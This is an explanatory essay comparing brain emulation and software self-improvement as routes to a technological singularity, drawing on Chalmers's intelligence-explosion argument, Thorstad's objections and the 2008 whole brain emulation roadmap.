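# Two Routes to a Technological Singularity: Emulated Human Brains and Software-Built Minds

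## The two singularity hypotheses

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which progress accelerates so much that it breaks the continuity of human history, usually because minds more intelligent than ours have taken over invention. People who expect a singularity disagree about where those minds would come from. Some expect engineers to build them as software. Others, many of them transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind), expect them to be enhanced humans or copies of human brains running on computers.

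In their introduction to *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume of essays for and against the idea of a singularity, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) describe two scenarios. In one, software-based minds enter a runaway cycle of self-improvement, and each generation is more intelligent than the one before and appears sooner. In the other, enhancement technologies amplify human thinking until a posthuman race emerges that has overcome ageing, disease and death.

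Transhumanists disagree about the means. David Pearce, a British philosopher who co-wrote the introduction, expects enhanced humans to keep a biological core. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist with a chapter in the same volume, puts his hopes in whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its internal causal dynamics and behaviour. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses the same prospect as "uploading", where an upload is an emulation of a person's brain, considered as a continuation or copy of that person. The biologist Dennis Bray, who also contributed to the volume, is more doubtful. He concludes from the brain's biochemistry that a working emulation may need much more than a model of neurons and synapses.

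*Singularity Hypotheses* gives each scenario its own part. It also has a part on concerns about artificial superintelligence and another for sceptics, but none on concerns about posthuman superintelligence. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, later made that contrast explicit. He complained that journalists, including some who set out to debunk myths about AI, were conflating a usually dystopian story about machines with a usually utopian one about people. He proposed asking "AI or IA?", where IA stands for intelligence amplification, and he expected a race between the two. But the moral contrast between the two stories is too neat, since Eden himself warns that a superintelligence of any origin, including a posthuman one, might be as indifferent to ordinary humans as we are to the pigs we farm.

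### What the labels mean

In the 2012 volume, "posthuman" mostly means an enhanced human or the descendant of one, and "transhuman" means someone partway there. Other writers use "posthuman" more broadly. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "Post-Human era" for the time after any intelligence greater than ours arrives. Transhumanists often define a posthuman as a being whose basic capacities exceed ours so far that it is no longer clearly human, so a wholly synthetic AI with no human ancestor can qualify, as can an upload. Usage varies even within the volume. David Roden, in the part on posthuman superintelligence, worries that our moral heritage may vanish once superintelligent minds emerge, whether artificial or biological in origin.

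"Posthumanism" has a different meaning in cultural theory. Scholars such as Donna Haraway and N. Katherine Hayles use it for a criticism of humanism, particularly the belief in one universal human nature, autonomous and rational. They make no forecast about superintelligence. Hayles also questions the idea that the body is just a container for the mind, which is close to the idea that makes uploading seem possible.

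Some philosophers have narrowed the meaning of "singularity". Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who argues against the singularity hypothesis, defines it as a claim about artificial agents that gain the ability to improve their own intelligence. This definition excludes the transhumanist scenario.

Two plainer names avoid most of this. The **emulation route** reaches greater-than-human intelligence by emulating human brains and then speeding up, copying or improving the emulations. The **software route** reaches it by building software minds that help to build better ones. A software mind is an artificial intelligence that engineers design or train without copying a particular brain. An emulation also runs as a program on a computer, so the two kinds of mind differ in where their design comes from. Pearce's biological enhancement belongs to neither route, although it shares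 its aims and many of its supporters with emulation.

### Common ancestors

The ideas behind both routes come from the same few texts. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress and changes in the way people live. Both trends seemed to be speeding towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge noticed that the remark does not concern superhuman minds, and thought von Neumann was referring to ordinary progress.

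In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed the mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

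That date has passed, but the inference does not depend on it. The premise that a machine can design a better one does not establish how long the redesign takes or how much better the successor will be. Chalmers later rebuilt the argument with explicit premises, partly to deal with such gaps. Good was less committed to one starting point than many of his readers. He held that the designers would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how groups of neurons store memory and meaning.

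Vinge listed several means by which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as a single intelligence;
- interfaces so intimate that a person and a computer together count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge's list does not mention copying a brain into a computer by name. He grouped networks and interfaces as intelligence amplification and thought this was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. His essay, which did the most to popularise the singularity, thus contains an argument for starting from people. Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

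Eden and colleagues looked for what all accounts of a singularity share and settled on two criteria. One is acceleration, meaning a rising rate of growth in some quantity such as computation per dollar or economic output. The other is discontinuity, meaning a turning point in history that might last hours or decades. They considered the two together necessary and sufficient for a text to be about a technological singularity. Eden's 2016 report adds superintelligence as a third criterion and explains that the earlier definition had taken it as implied.

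According to Eden and colleagues, most authors use "singularity" by analogy with black holes, though the word suggests a curve that rises to infinity at a certain date. An outside observer cannot see past a black hole's event horizon, and people before a singularity similarly could not foresee or understand what comes after it. This makes discontinuity partly a claim about our ignorance, which is harder to test than a claim about a growth rate.

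Critics in the same volume attack different criteria. Theodore Modis claims that technological progress always levels off after appearing to accelerate. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the acceleration, and even the superintelligence, but sees no reason why this step should matter more on a cosmic scale than earlier leaps in complexity. Modis's objection is more damaging to both routes. An S-shaped curve looks like an accelerating one until it bends, so past acceleration alone cannot show that progress will remain as fast. Predicting that also requires knowing what is improving and what could hold it back.

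### Faster minds, more minds, better minds

In iterative self-improvement, each generation of minds helps produce a more capable next generation. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which the gains come faster and faster. Both terms apply to any kind of mind, including programs, emulations and people with edited genes.

The outcome depends on how quickly the time between generations shrinks. If the first generation takes two years to produce its successor and every later generation takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never reaches four. Any number of generations would fit into four years if there were no physical limits. If generation *n* instead takes 2/*n* years, each still takes less time than the last, but the sum 2 + 1 + ⅔ + ½ + … grows without limit, so there is no date by which an unlimited number of generations has appeared.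 An observer who saw only the first two or three generations would find the two cases hard to tell apart.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) reviewed models ranging from conceptual sketches to detailed accounts of economic growth, and reported that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Whether returns actually increase is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between emulated brains and software-built minds.

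It also depends on what "more capable" means. A mind can become faster and think the same thoughts in less time. Minds can become more numerous, so that more of them work at once. Or a mind can improve in quality and have thoughts its predecessor could not have reached in any amount of time.

Vinge calls a mind with human abilities and a fast clock "weakly superhuman". His example is a mind that runs a million times faster than its keepers. It would do more than 57,000 years of thinking in three calendar weeks, and he guesses it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. "Strong superhumanity" would be an improvement in the thinking itself. He illustrates the difference with a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. He observes that most speculation about superintelligence is based on the weak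 version.

Extra copies of a mind and extra speed help in different ways. A thousand equal minds can work on a thousand separate problems at once, but they are little help with a proof or design in which each step depends on the result of the one before. One mind running a thousand times faster can finish that kind of work sooner. Extra speed does not shorten the wait for an experiment's cells to grow or for a factory to deliver a part.

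The emulation route offers speed and copies almost as soon as it works. If one emulation of a competent engineer runs, a second costs only the hardware, and a faster computer speeds up both. Improving the quality of an emulation's thinking is harder, because it starts with the abilities of the person whose brain was emulated, and someone must still find out which changes to a network of billions of neurons would improve them.

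Software minds share the first two advantages and are easier to alter. Pearce (2012) points out in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that programs on digital computers run ever faster, can be copied without limit, work on many kinds of hardware, and are easy to edit, test and debug. But the software route lacks emulation's guaranteed starting point. A faithful emulation of an engineer can do engineering from its first day, whereas a software mind has to acquire each ability it needs before it can contribute to its own successor. It may be far ahead of people in some abilities and behind them in others.

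### Enhancement without computers

Pearce knows these advantages and still expects our successors to be biological. His scenario begins with parents who select the genes of their embryos and later edit them. Each generation would be somewhat more intelligent than its parents and better able to redesign its own children, which is a simple form of iterative self-improvement. The length of a human generation limits the pace, and Pearce expects the cumulative gains to take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. He declines to call that a singularity.

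He puts more weight on adults who edit the genes in their own living cells. They would simulate combinations of edits on a computer, apply the best, and use their improved brains to plan the next round. Software specialized for one kind of task would help them throughout, so people would drive the intelligence explosion rather than watch it.

One of Pearce's examples illustrates the difficulty. Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor that contributes to learning. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who copies the edit and then adds a variant of a second gene, SCN9A, to dull the pain. He concedes that the factors to consider multiply quickly as the edits accumulate. Because humans live so long, controlled trials would take decades, and no two subjects except identical twins have the same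 genes. The mouse study provides some evidence for a first round of improvement, but Pearce offers none for a second round, in which the enhanced animal designs its own next enhancement.

Even if the edits worked, they would yield only one of the three gains to any significant degree. A better brain made of neurons would still run at about the speed of neurons, and nobody could copy the person overnight. These limits are a large part of why emulation appeals to transhumanists who want to keep up with machines. Chalmers thinks that people who want to be as fast and capable as machines will probably have to give up the biological parts of their minds altogether.

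### What an emulation might preserve

Transhumanists hope that emulation will preserve the person, with memories, character and attachments as well as intelligence, and let them go on living without a body that ages. Some also hope that human values will survive. Koene grants that intelligence brings autonomy and that emulated minds may come to hold values we find alien, but he hopes that human values will have a significant role in minds that originate in our own brains. Eden's report quotes Pearce's question, "Will our successors be our descendants?" With emulation, the answer could be yes, and some of the successors might be people alive today.

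Whether the answer would really be yes depends on two old philosophical problems. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) discusses first whether an upload would be conscious and then whether it would be the same person as the original.

On consciousness, Chalmers imagines tiny devices that replace the neurons of a brain one by one. Each device does exactly what its neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. Consciousness might vanish at a single replacement, but he finds it hard to believe that one neuron, or part of one, makes the difference between a full inner life and none. It might instead fade gradually, leaving people who no longer experienced sound or colour but sincerely insisted that everything was normal. He finds this nearly as hard to believe. He concludes that consciousness would stay, and that it depends on a system's causal organisation and not on what it is made of.

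The argument relies on the alternatives seeming absurd, and it will not persuade anyone who holds that consciousness is essentially biological. Chalmers admits that nobody knows how a silicon system could be conscious, but replies that the same is true of brains.

He is less sure about identity, because organisation cannot settle it. A perfect twin would have my organisation but would not be me. Suppose a scanner uploads Dave and leaves his brain unharmed. Two conscious beings would then exist, and the natural view is that the one with the body is Dave and the other is a copy. If the upload is only a copy while the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn the copy into Dave.

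Chalmers contrasts this with a slower procedure in which silicon circuits replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month. After a hundred months none of the biological brain remains, yet no single month seems to be the one in which he dies. If Dave survives this, he presumably also survives when the same steps take hours or minutes. In the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once, which is destructive uploading. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive the gradual process. He leans towards optimism about the instant one but would hesitate to undergo it.

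His colleagues are also divided. A 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, though not about uploading. Of those who answered, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent towards the view that the traveller dies. Diane Proudfoot represents the sceptics in the 2012 volume with her chapter "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?" Eden and colleagues count her among the critics who regard the singularity as a religious notion.

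For anyone deciding whether to upload, the most important questions are whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. These questions matter much less to the prospects of an intelligence explosion. Chalmers stipulates an upload that reproduces the original brain's behaviour, and such an upload would design the same circuits and find the same errors whether or not it was conscious or the same person. A conscious upload that was the same person but ran at a hundredth of the speed of a brain would not accelerate progress.

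Pearce rejects this separation. He believes that digital computers are "zombies" with no experience, and that consciousness performs computations that they therefore cannot. If he is right, a digital emulation would fall short of the original brain in behaviour as well as experience, which calls into question whether a faithful emulation can exist on a digital computer. Chalmers leaves room for a related doubt by noting that his argument assumes a computer can simulate what each part of the brain does.

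## Chalmers's argument that each machine would build a better one

I. J. Good argued for an intelligence explosion in only a few sentences. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to decide which premise fails. He thought the case was strong enough to deserve serious attention, though he did not claim to have a proof, and he listed where it might fail.

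### The premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes:

1. Someone will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
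3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers deliberately keeps the time qualifiers loose. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" means the waits in the three premises added together. Many advocates of the singularity expect the sequence to happen much sooner. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he gave it better than even odds of arriving by 2100. He thought software was the bottleneck, so he put little trust in forecasts that extrapolate the speed of chips.

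A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems might see no advantage in creating successors. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely reason an explosion would not happen.

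Chalmers avoids defining a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would make his conclusion almost empty. But he admits that the boundary is blurred. If machines run short of energy, one could say that a defeater stopped them from using their capacity, in which case the argument survives, or that they never had the capacity, in which case a premise is false. Several objections to his argument concern obstacles of this kind.

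Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. He uses "intelligence" to mean behaviour and the disposition to behave in certain ways, so doubts about whether an emulation would be conscious do not count against premise 1.

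Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only a tiny fraction of planets, any beings who ask how hard it is to produce will find themselves on one of those planets, so our own existence is weak evidence about the difficulty. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper. Partly because of this objection, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation to show that human-level AI is possible.

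Arkady Plotnitsky, one of the commentators, suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate in the time allowed. Chalmers replied with what he called a seat-of-the-pants estimate. He expected good simulations of individual cells and their connections by 2100, and allowed a second century for whatever structure remained and a third for the body and its surroundings. This is much slower than the decades that some proponents of emulation have in mind, and it fits premise 1 only because "before long" allows so much time.

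### Extendible methods and the limit of a perfect copy

Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that can itself easily be improved to yield more intelligent ones. If the first AI comes from such a method, AI+ follows almost by definition, but the claim that it will come from one needs defending.

Not every method of creating human-level intelligence can be improved to create greater intelligence. Chalmers remarks that getting better at biological reproduction would not give us more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit. Engineers might make an early, faulty emulation more capable by correcting its errors, but once it behaves as the original brain does, greater accuracy would not make it more intelligent. Chalmers concludes that "brain emulation on its own is not clearly a path to AI+", and that some other path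 would have to supplement it.

Chalmers thinks emulation could still help in several ways. Emulated brains on fast hardware, or in large clusters, might create AI+ much sooner than we could. Engineers might modify the emulations to make them more intelligent. Researchers might also learn enough from brain simulations to build AI+ by other means.

Software methods look easier to extend than brain emulation. People have found ways to improve almost every program ever written, so they could probably improve a directly programmed AI too. If machine learning or artificial evolution produced the first AI, researchers could improve the algorithm or run it for longer. The software method that produced the first human-level machine can therefore go on to produce its successor, whereas emulation stops at human level and researchers would need another method to go further.

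A method that doesn't copy a brain can have the same limit as one that does, which makes the contrast between them less sharp. If a learning system's only aim is to reproduce what people would do, better learning brings it closer to human performance but not beyond it. Extendibility therefore depends on the method's goal as well as on whether the result is a program.

Chalmers closes the gap in premise 2 with a second possibility: if a non-extendible method comes first, it will help people find an extendible one. He supports this in his 2012 reply, where he answers the AI researcher Igor Aleksander's objection that designing a mind superior to ours would require complete knowledge of our own. Chalmers says that brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI with little theoretical understanding, and that the understanding could come later, once researchers had an emulation they could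 easily experiment on. An explosion could therefore begin with emulated people and continue with minds that are not emulations.

Another AI researcher, Drew McDermott, objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers agreed but noted that premise 2 needs only one modest extension, from human level to slightly above it. Beyond that point, he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods.

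### The proportionality thesis

Premise 3 is a stricter form of Good's argument. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, human or machine, and let δ be the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. AI₁ should then be able to create a system, AI₂, that is at least δ times as intelligent as the best system AI₀ could create. The same reasoning gives AI₃, AI₄ and so on, each at least δ times as intelligent as its creator.

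The step from one machine to the next relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that a gain in intelligence yields at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose δ is 1.1, so each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence. Since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107, forty-nine generations are enough. The thesis only has to hold over that range, for some type of system we can build.

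If each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one, growth can level off. Chalmers considers a series in which a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Multiplying 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … gives a total that never exceeds about 1.21, so however many generations follow, the machines never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the people who started the process.

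McDermott made the same point in his commentary. Chalmers replied that his own premises rule out such a series because they require every step to be at least δ. That is correct, but the dispute then becomes whether real machines could keep taking steps of that size.

Chalmers gives little evidence that each machine could build a better one. He expects a 10 per cent gain in the relevant abilities to lead to intellectual breakthroughs, and so to a next gain of well over 10 per cent. He also suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing's ability led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing important.

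Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two objections to the Turing example. First, the example covers a single, favourable moment, when no one had yet made the easy discoveries in computing. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and the machines he designed had no obvious ability to design anything themselves. I think both objections succeed. At most, the example shows that a small advantage can have a large effect once, not that it can do so forty-nine times in succession.

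Chalmers came to think that the argument might depend on this thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries he received focused on it. He also reported a parody that a teacher had suggested at a discussion in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Because teachers also teach teachers, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

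Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and he suspects that the limits of the brain would soon bring diminishing returns. He leaves open the possibility that designing AI is different. This is more plausible for software minds than for emulations, which would inherit the brain's limits until someone worked out how to change its architecture.

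Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that does not assume intelligence is a single quantity. It relies on a capacity G for which any increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with more of G. Programming ability may be one such capacity. The argument also involves a capacity H that people care about, such as skill at some kind of reasoning. If we can create systems with more G than we have, and if large enough gains in G always bring some gain in H, both will grow far beyond human levels. This version answers the objection that intelligence is not one thing, but it could fail in a new way, because machines could become ever better programmers without becoming much better at anything else we value.

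### The speed explosion

Chalmers does not count a mind as more intelligent if it is only faster. Speed has its own feedback loop, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985 and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, summarized in a few lines in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work by human-level machines. These years are subjective, so a machine that runs twice as fast finishes them in half the calendar time.

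The first doubling then takes two calendar years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, so the total never quite reaches four years. Chalmers also assumes that each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. After ten generations, just under four years in, the machines would run 1,024 times as fast as at the start and be about 2.6 times as intelligent, so most of the early change would come from speed.

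The arithmetic becomes unrealistic when carried further. The eleventh doubling would have to take about 17 hours and the twenty-first about a minute. In that minute, the machines would have to finish a new processor design, a factory would have to make the chips, and someone would have to install them, but faster thinking shortens only the design work.

This is why it matters in practice how long it takes to go once round the feedback loop, which Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He proves that capability in such a process can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If there is a minimum generation time, growth may still be faster than exponential, but capability never becomes infinite, however large the gains.

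Suppose that no new generation of chips can take less than six months. The first two doublings still take two years and one year, and every later one takes six months. Speed then no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. Ten doublings take seven years instead of four, but that is still much faster than the twenty years they would take at the original pace of one every two years.

Chalmers does not rely on the infinite version, which he says relativity and quantum mechanics rule out. Even in a classical universe, he adds, a finite supply of energy would rule it out. He expects speed and intelligence to approach whatever the physical limits are, and sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near them. The minimum generation time matters more to his argument, because it determines how soon "soon after" is. With the six-month minimum, forty-nine generations would take about 26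 years, which still counts as "within decades", compared with 98 years if every generation took two years.

Because it needs no improvement in the quality of thought, the speed explosion works as well for emulated chip designers as for software minds.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human levels of it. He disputes the claim that a long period of exponential or even faster growth would follow, lasting until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18.

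Thorstad argues that claims like that need extraordinary evidence. Like Modis, he warns that fast growth can level off. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population growth, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and he cites a projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Chalmers's conclusion requires much slower growth than Bostrom's curve, which reaches infinity in 18 months. A hundredfold gain in thirty years requires exponential growth of about 17 per cent a year. It would still be unusual for a quantity like intelligence to grow at that rate for so long, so this reply reduces the burden of proof but does not remove it.

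Thorstad has softened his verdict slightly. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of his working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022), but "undersupported" in the published abstract. In the body of both versions he writes that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, though he adds in the published one that others may disagree.

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought reply to the recent sceptics. They distinguish a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version has much better arguments for it, faces weaker objections, and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. If they are right, most of the worry would remain even if Thorstad is right about extreme growth. They also defend the strong version, using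 a mathematical model and evidence about progress in machine learning.

**Ideas get harder to find.** Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Thorstad reports that drug companies won approval for over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and for less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, continued only because the industry spent far more labour and capital on it. Thorstad thinks the decline comes from the problems themselves, so better researchers would face it too. Even a small decline in productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

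The best reply is that research effort would also grow from round to round. Semiconductor firms had to recruit and pay every additional engineer, whereas in an intelligence explosion each improvement in AI adds to the effort available for the next. Falling productivity stops the process only if it outpaces that growth, so the outcome depends on whether the returns to research are above a threshold. The threshold remains when discoveries come at random. In the model of *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), an explosion is almost certain if returns are above it and impossible otherwise.

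Diminishing returns apply to emulations too. Bostrom suggests that progress might speed up once the first emulation is running, because engineers could simplify the model and emulate other people's brains. Thorstad agrees that the first improvements might come quickly, but he sees no reason to think that pace would last and notes that Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns before long.

**Bottlenecks.** One slow step can hold up a whole process. If a program spends a tenth of its running time on a step that nobody can shorten, speeding up everything else makes it at most ten times faster. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues and extends it to mines, factories and power plants. One possible reply is that inventors often find a procedure that avoids the slow step, and more intelligent machines should be good at this. The reply works better for algorithms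 than for building a chip factory, where slow steps are harder to avoid, and this is another reason to expect the generation time to have a minimum.

**Physical limits.** Moore's law has run into several limits at once. Denser circuits produce more heat, a new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars, and transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers expects the available energy to last for many generations of AI+, and thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the upper limit of intelligence. The two positions are compatible, because Chalmers is discussing how high the limit is, while Thorstad is discussing how much growth slows before reaching it.

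**Better hardware may add little intelligence.** The number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, and Thorstad doubts that many readers would accept this. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who compared computing power with performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially but performance improved only linearly.

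But whether that performance is linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a player gains 400 points every decade, their rating rises linearly, but their odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Chalmers anticipated this problem, noting that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. This dependence on scale weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it also leaves the proportionality thesis without a clear meaning until someone chooses and defends a scale.

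In a related dispute under the forum post announcing *Rebooting the Singularity*, a commenter pointed out that language models need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy. The commenter doubted that doubling the computing power would double the number of "AI researchers". Kirk-Giannini replied that a copied researcher works on a different task in parallel, rather than making another attempt at the same one. He imagined a company copying Ava, a talented engineer, instead of hiring more people. New hires would get worse on average because the company would hire the best candidates first, while the copies could retrain and develop new ideas.

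The commenter accepted this for a few copies. But a whole company of Avas would share her blind spots, and science often advances through disagreement between people who think differently. Ava could equally be an emulation, so this problem affects both routes. Someone who could emulate many different people could easily fix it.

### The slowdown hypothesis

In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Plebe and Perconti make a broader case for diminishing returns, the slowdown hypothesis. They find none of the philosophical objections to human-like AI really compelling. But they doubt that machines that had reached human intelligence would easily surpass it, and they read the recent history of neuroscience and AI as evidence against this.

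In his printed comment on their chapter, Yudkowsky writes that diminishing returns are easy to postulate and hard to reconcile with the past. Natural selection took far less time to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to us than it took to get from the first brains to *Australopithecus*. A roughly constant process of selection produced increasing results, and brains only about four times larger made an enormous difference. For an explosion not to happen, he argues, the returns would have to fall sharply just after the human level, when intelligence begins to feed back into its own design.

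The evolutionary evidence suggests that an abrupt ceiling at the human level would be an odd coincidence. But it concerns changes that natural selection made to brains, and nobody knows how hard those changes were compared with deliberately redesigning a mind. Yudkowsky also claims that the history of technology shows increasing output from roughly constant input. The semiconductor figures are evidence against this, since the input had to rise enormously just to sustain the doublings.

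He compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile where each neutron produces an average of 1.0006 new ones, so that without control rods their number grows exponentially. In this comparison, each generation needs only a small gain, provided that the factor stays above one. He and the sceptics disagree about whether it would.

### Speed and numbers alone

Chalmers argues that even if the quality of thought cannot rise much above the human level, a being could still be far beyond us. He imagines one that achieves in a second as much as the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He says this being would be at least as far beyond us as a human is beyond a dog, if not as far as a human is beyond a mouse.

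Emulations could in principle reach this point without an extendible method or the proportionality thesis, but they would need an extraordinary amount of hardware. To fit five years into one second, the computer would have to run hundreds of minds at about 158 million times normal speed. The example also leaves out much of the Manhattan Project's work, which was producing enriched uranium and plutonium in factories.

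## The 2008 roadmap for emulating a human brain

Chalmers relied on brain emulation to show that human-level AI is possible, but he offered only a rough guess at how long it would take. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) had already published a more detailed roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. It developed discussions from a two-day workshop in May 2007, to which the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, invited specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. In the roadmap's three stages, technicians would scan a preserved brain, software would translate the images into a model, and a computer would run the model with a simulated body and surroundings.

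Sandberg and Bostrom called the roadmap a first draft. They admitted that it is easy to be vague about a technology nobody has built, so they listed their main assumptions and suggested experiments that could test them. They left ethics, consciousness and personal identity for later.

### What counts as an emulation

Suppose a system has a state x that changes from one moment to the next by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input. A model simulates the system if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the system only if its internal states also follow f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling.

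*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of progress since the roadmap, illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

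It is unrealistic to require an emulation to match a brain exactly. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference would eventually make the model and the original diverge. But brains are noisy, and people remain themselves despite the noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest accepting a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a model would do things the person might well have done, though it would not predict exactly what they would have done on a given day.

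The roadmap ranks degrees of success. The first steps are a complete scan and a database of parts. The next is a model that shows recognisable brain activity, such as deep sleep, followed by one with the full range of human behaviour and learning, and then one that keeps most of the memories and skills of the person scanned. The roadmap lists three further criteria but does not examine them: whether the emulation could do a human job, whether it would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. An intelligence explosion depends on the first of these three.

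### Scanning a preserved brain

The most practical scan would destroy the brain. Technicians would preserve the tissue chemically or by freezing it, cut it into slices about 50 nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry signals away from neurons, are about 50 nanometres across, so the images would need a resolution of about 5 nanometres.

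At that resolution, a 1.4-litre brain contains about 1.1 × 10²¹ voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that coarser images would be enough for nine-tenths of the tissue, which leaves 1.1 × 10²⁰ voxels to capture at full resolution. The best technique they describe captured about a million voxels a second in 2008, so one microscope would have needed around 3.5 million years. They imagine that 1,000 microscopes with 1,000 beams each could finish in under four years. Slicing the brain would occupy another 1,000 machines for three and a half years, even if each worked ten times as fast as the existing prototype.

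This stage could fail if the images have gaps. Cutting damages tissue along the edges of each block, so software might join a long axon to the wrong partner on the other side. Even a scan with no gaps could lack essential information, because electron microscopes show shape but little chemistry. Some synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, are "silent" because they lack a certain kind of receptor, yet they look the same as working synapses in the images. An accurate wiring diagram could therefore be wrong about which connections work. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to solve this by staining the slices for particular proteins before imaging them.

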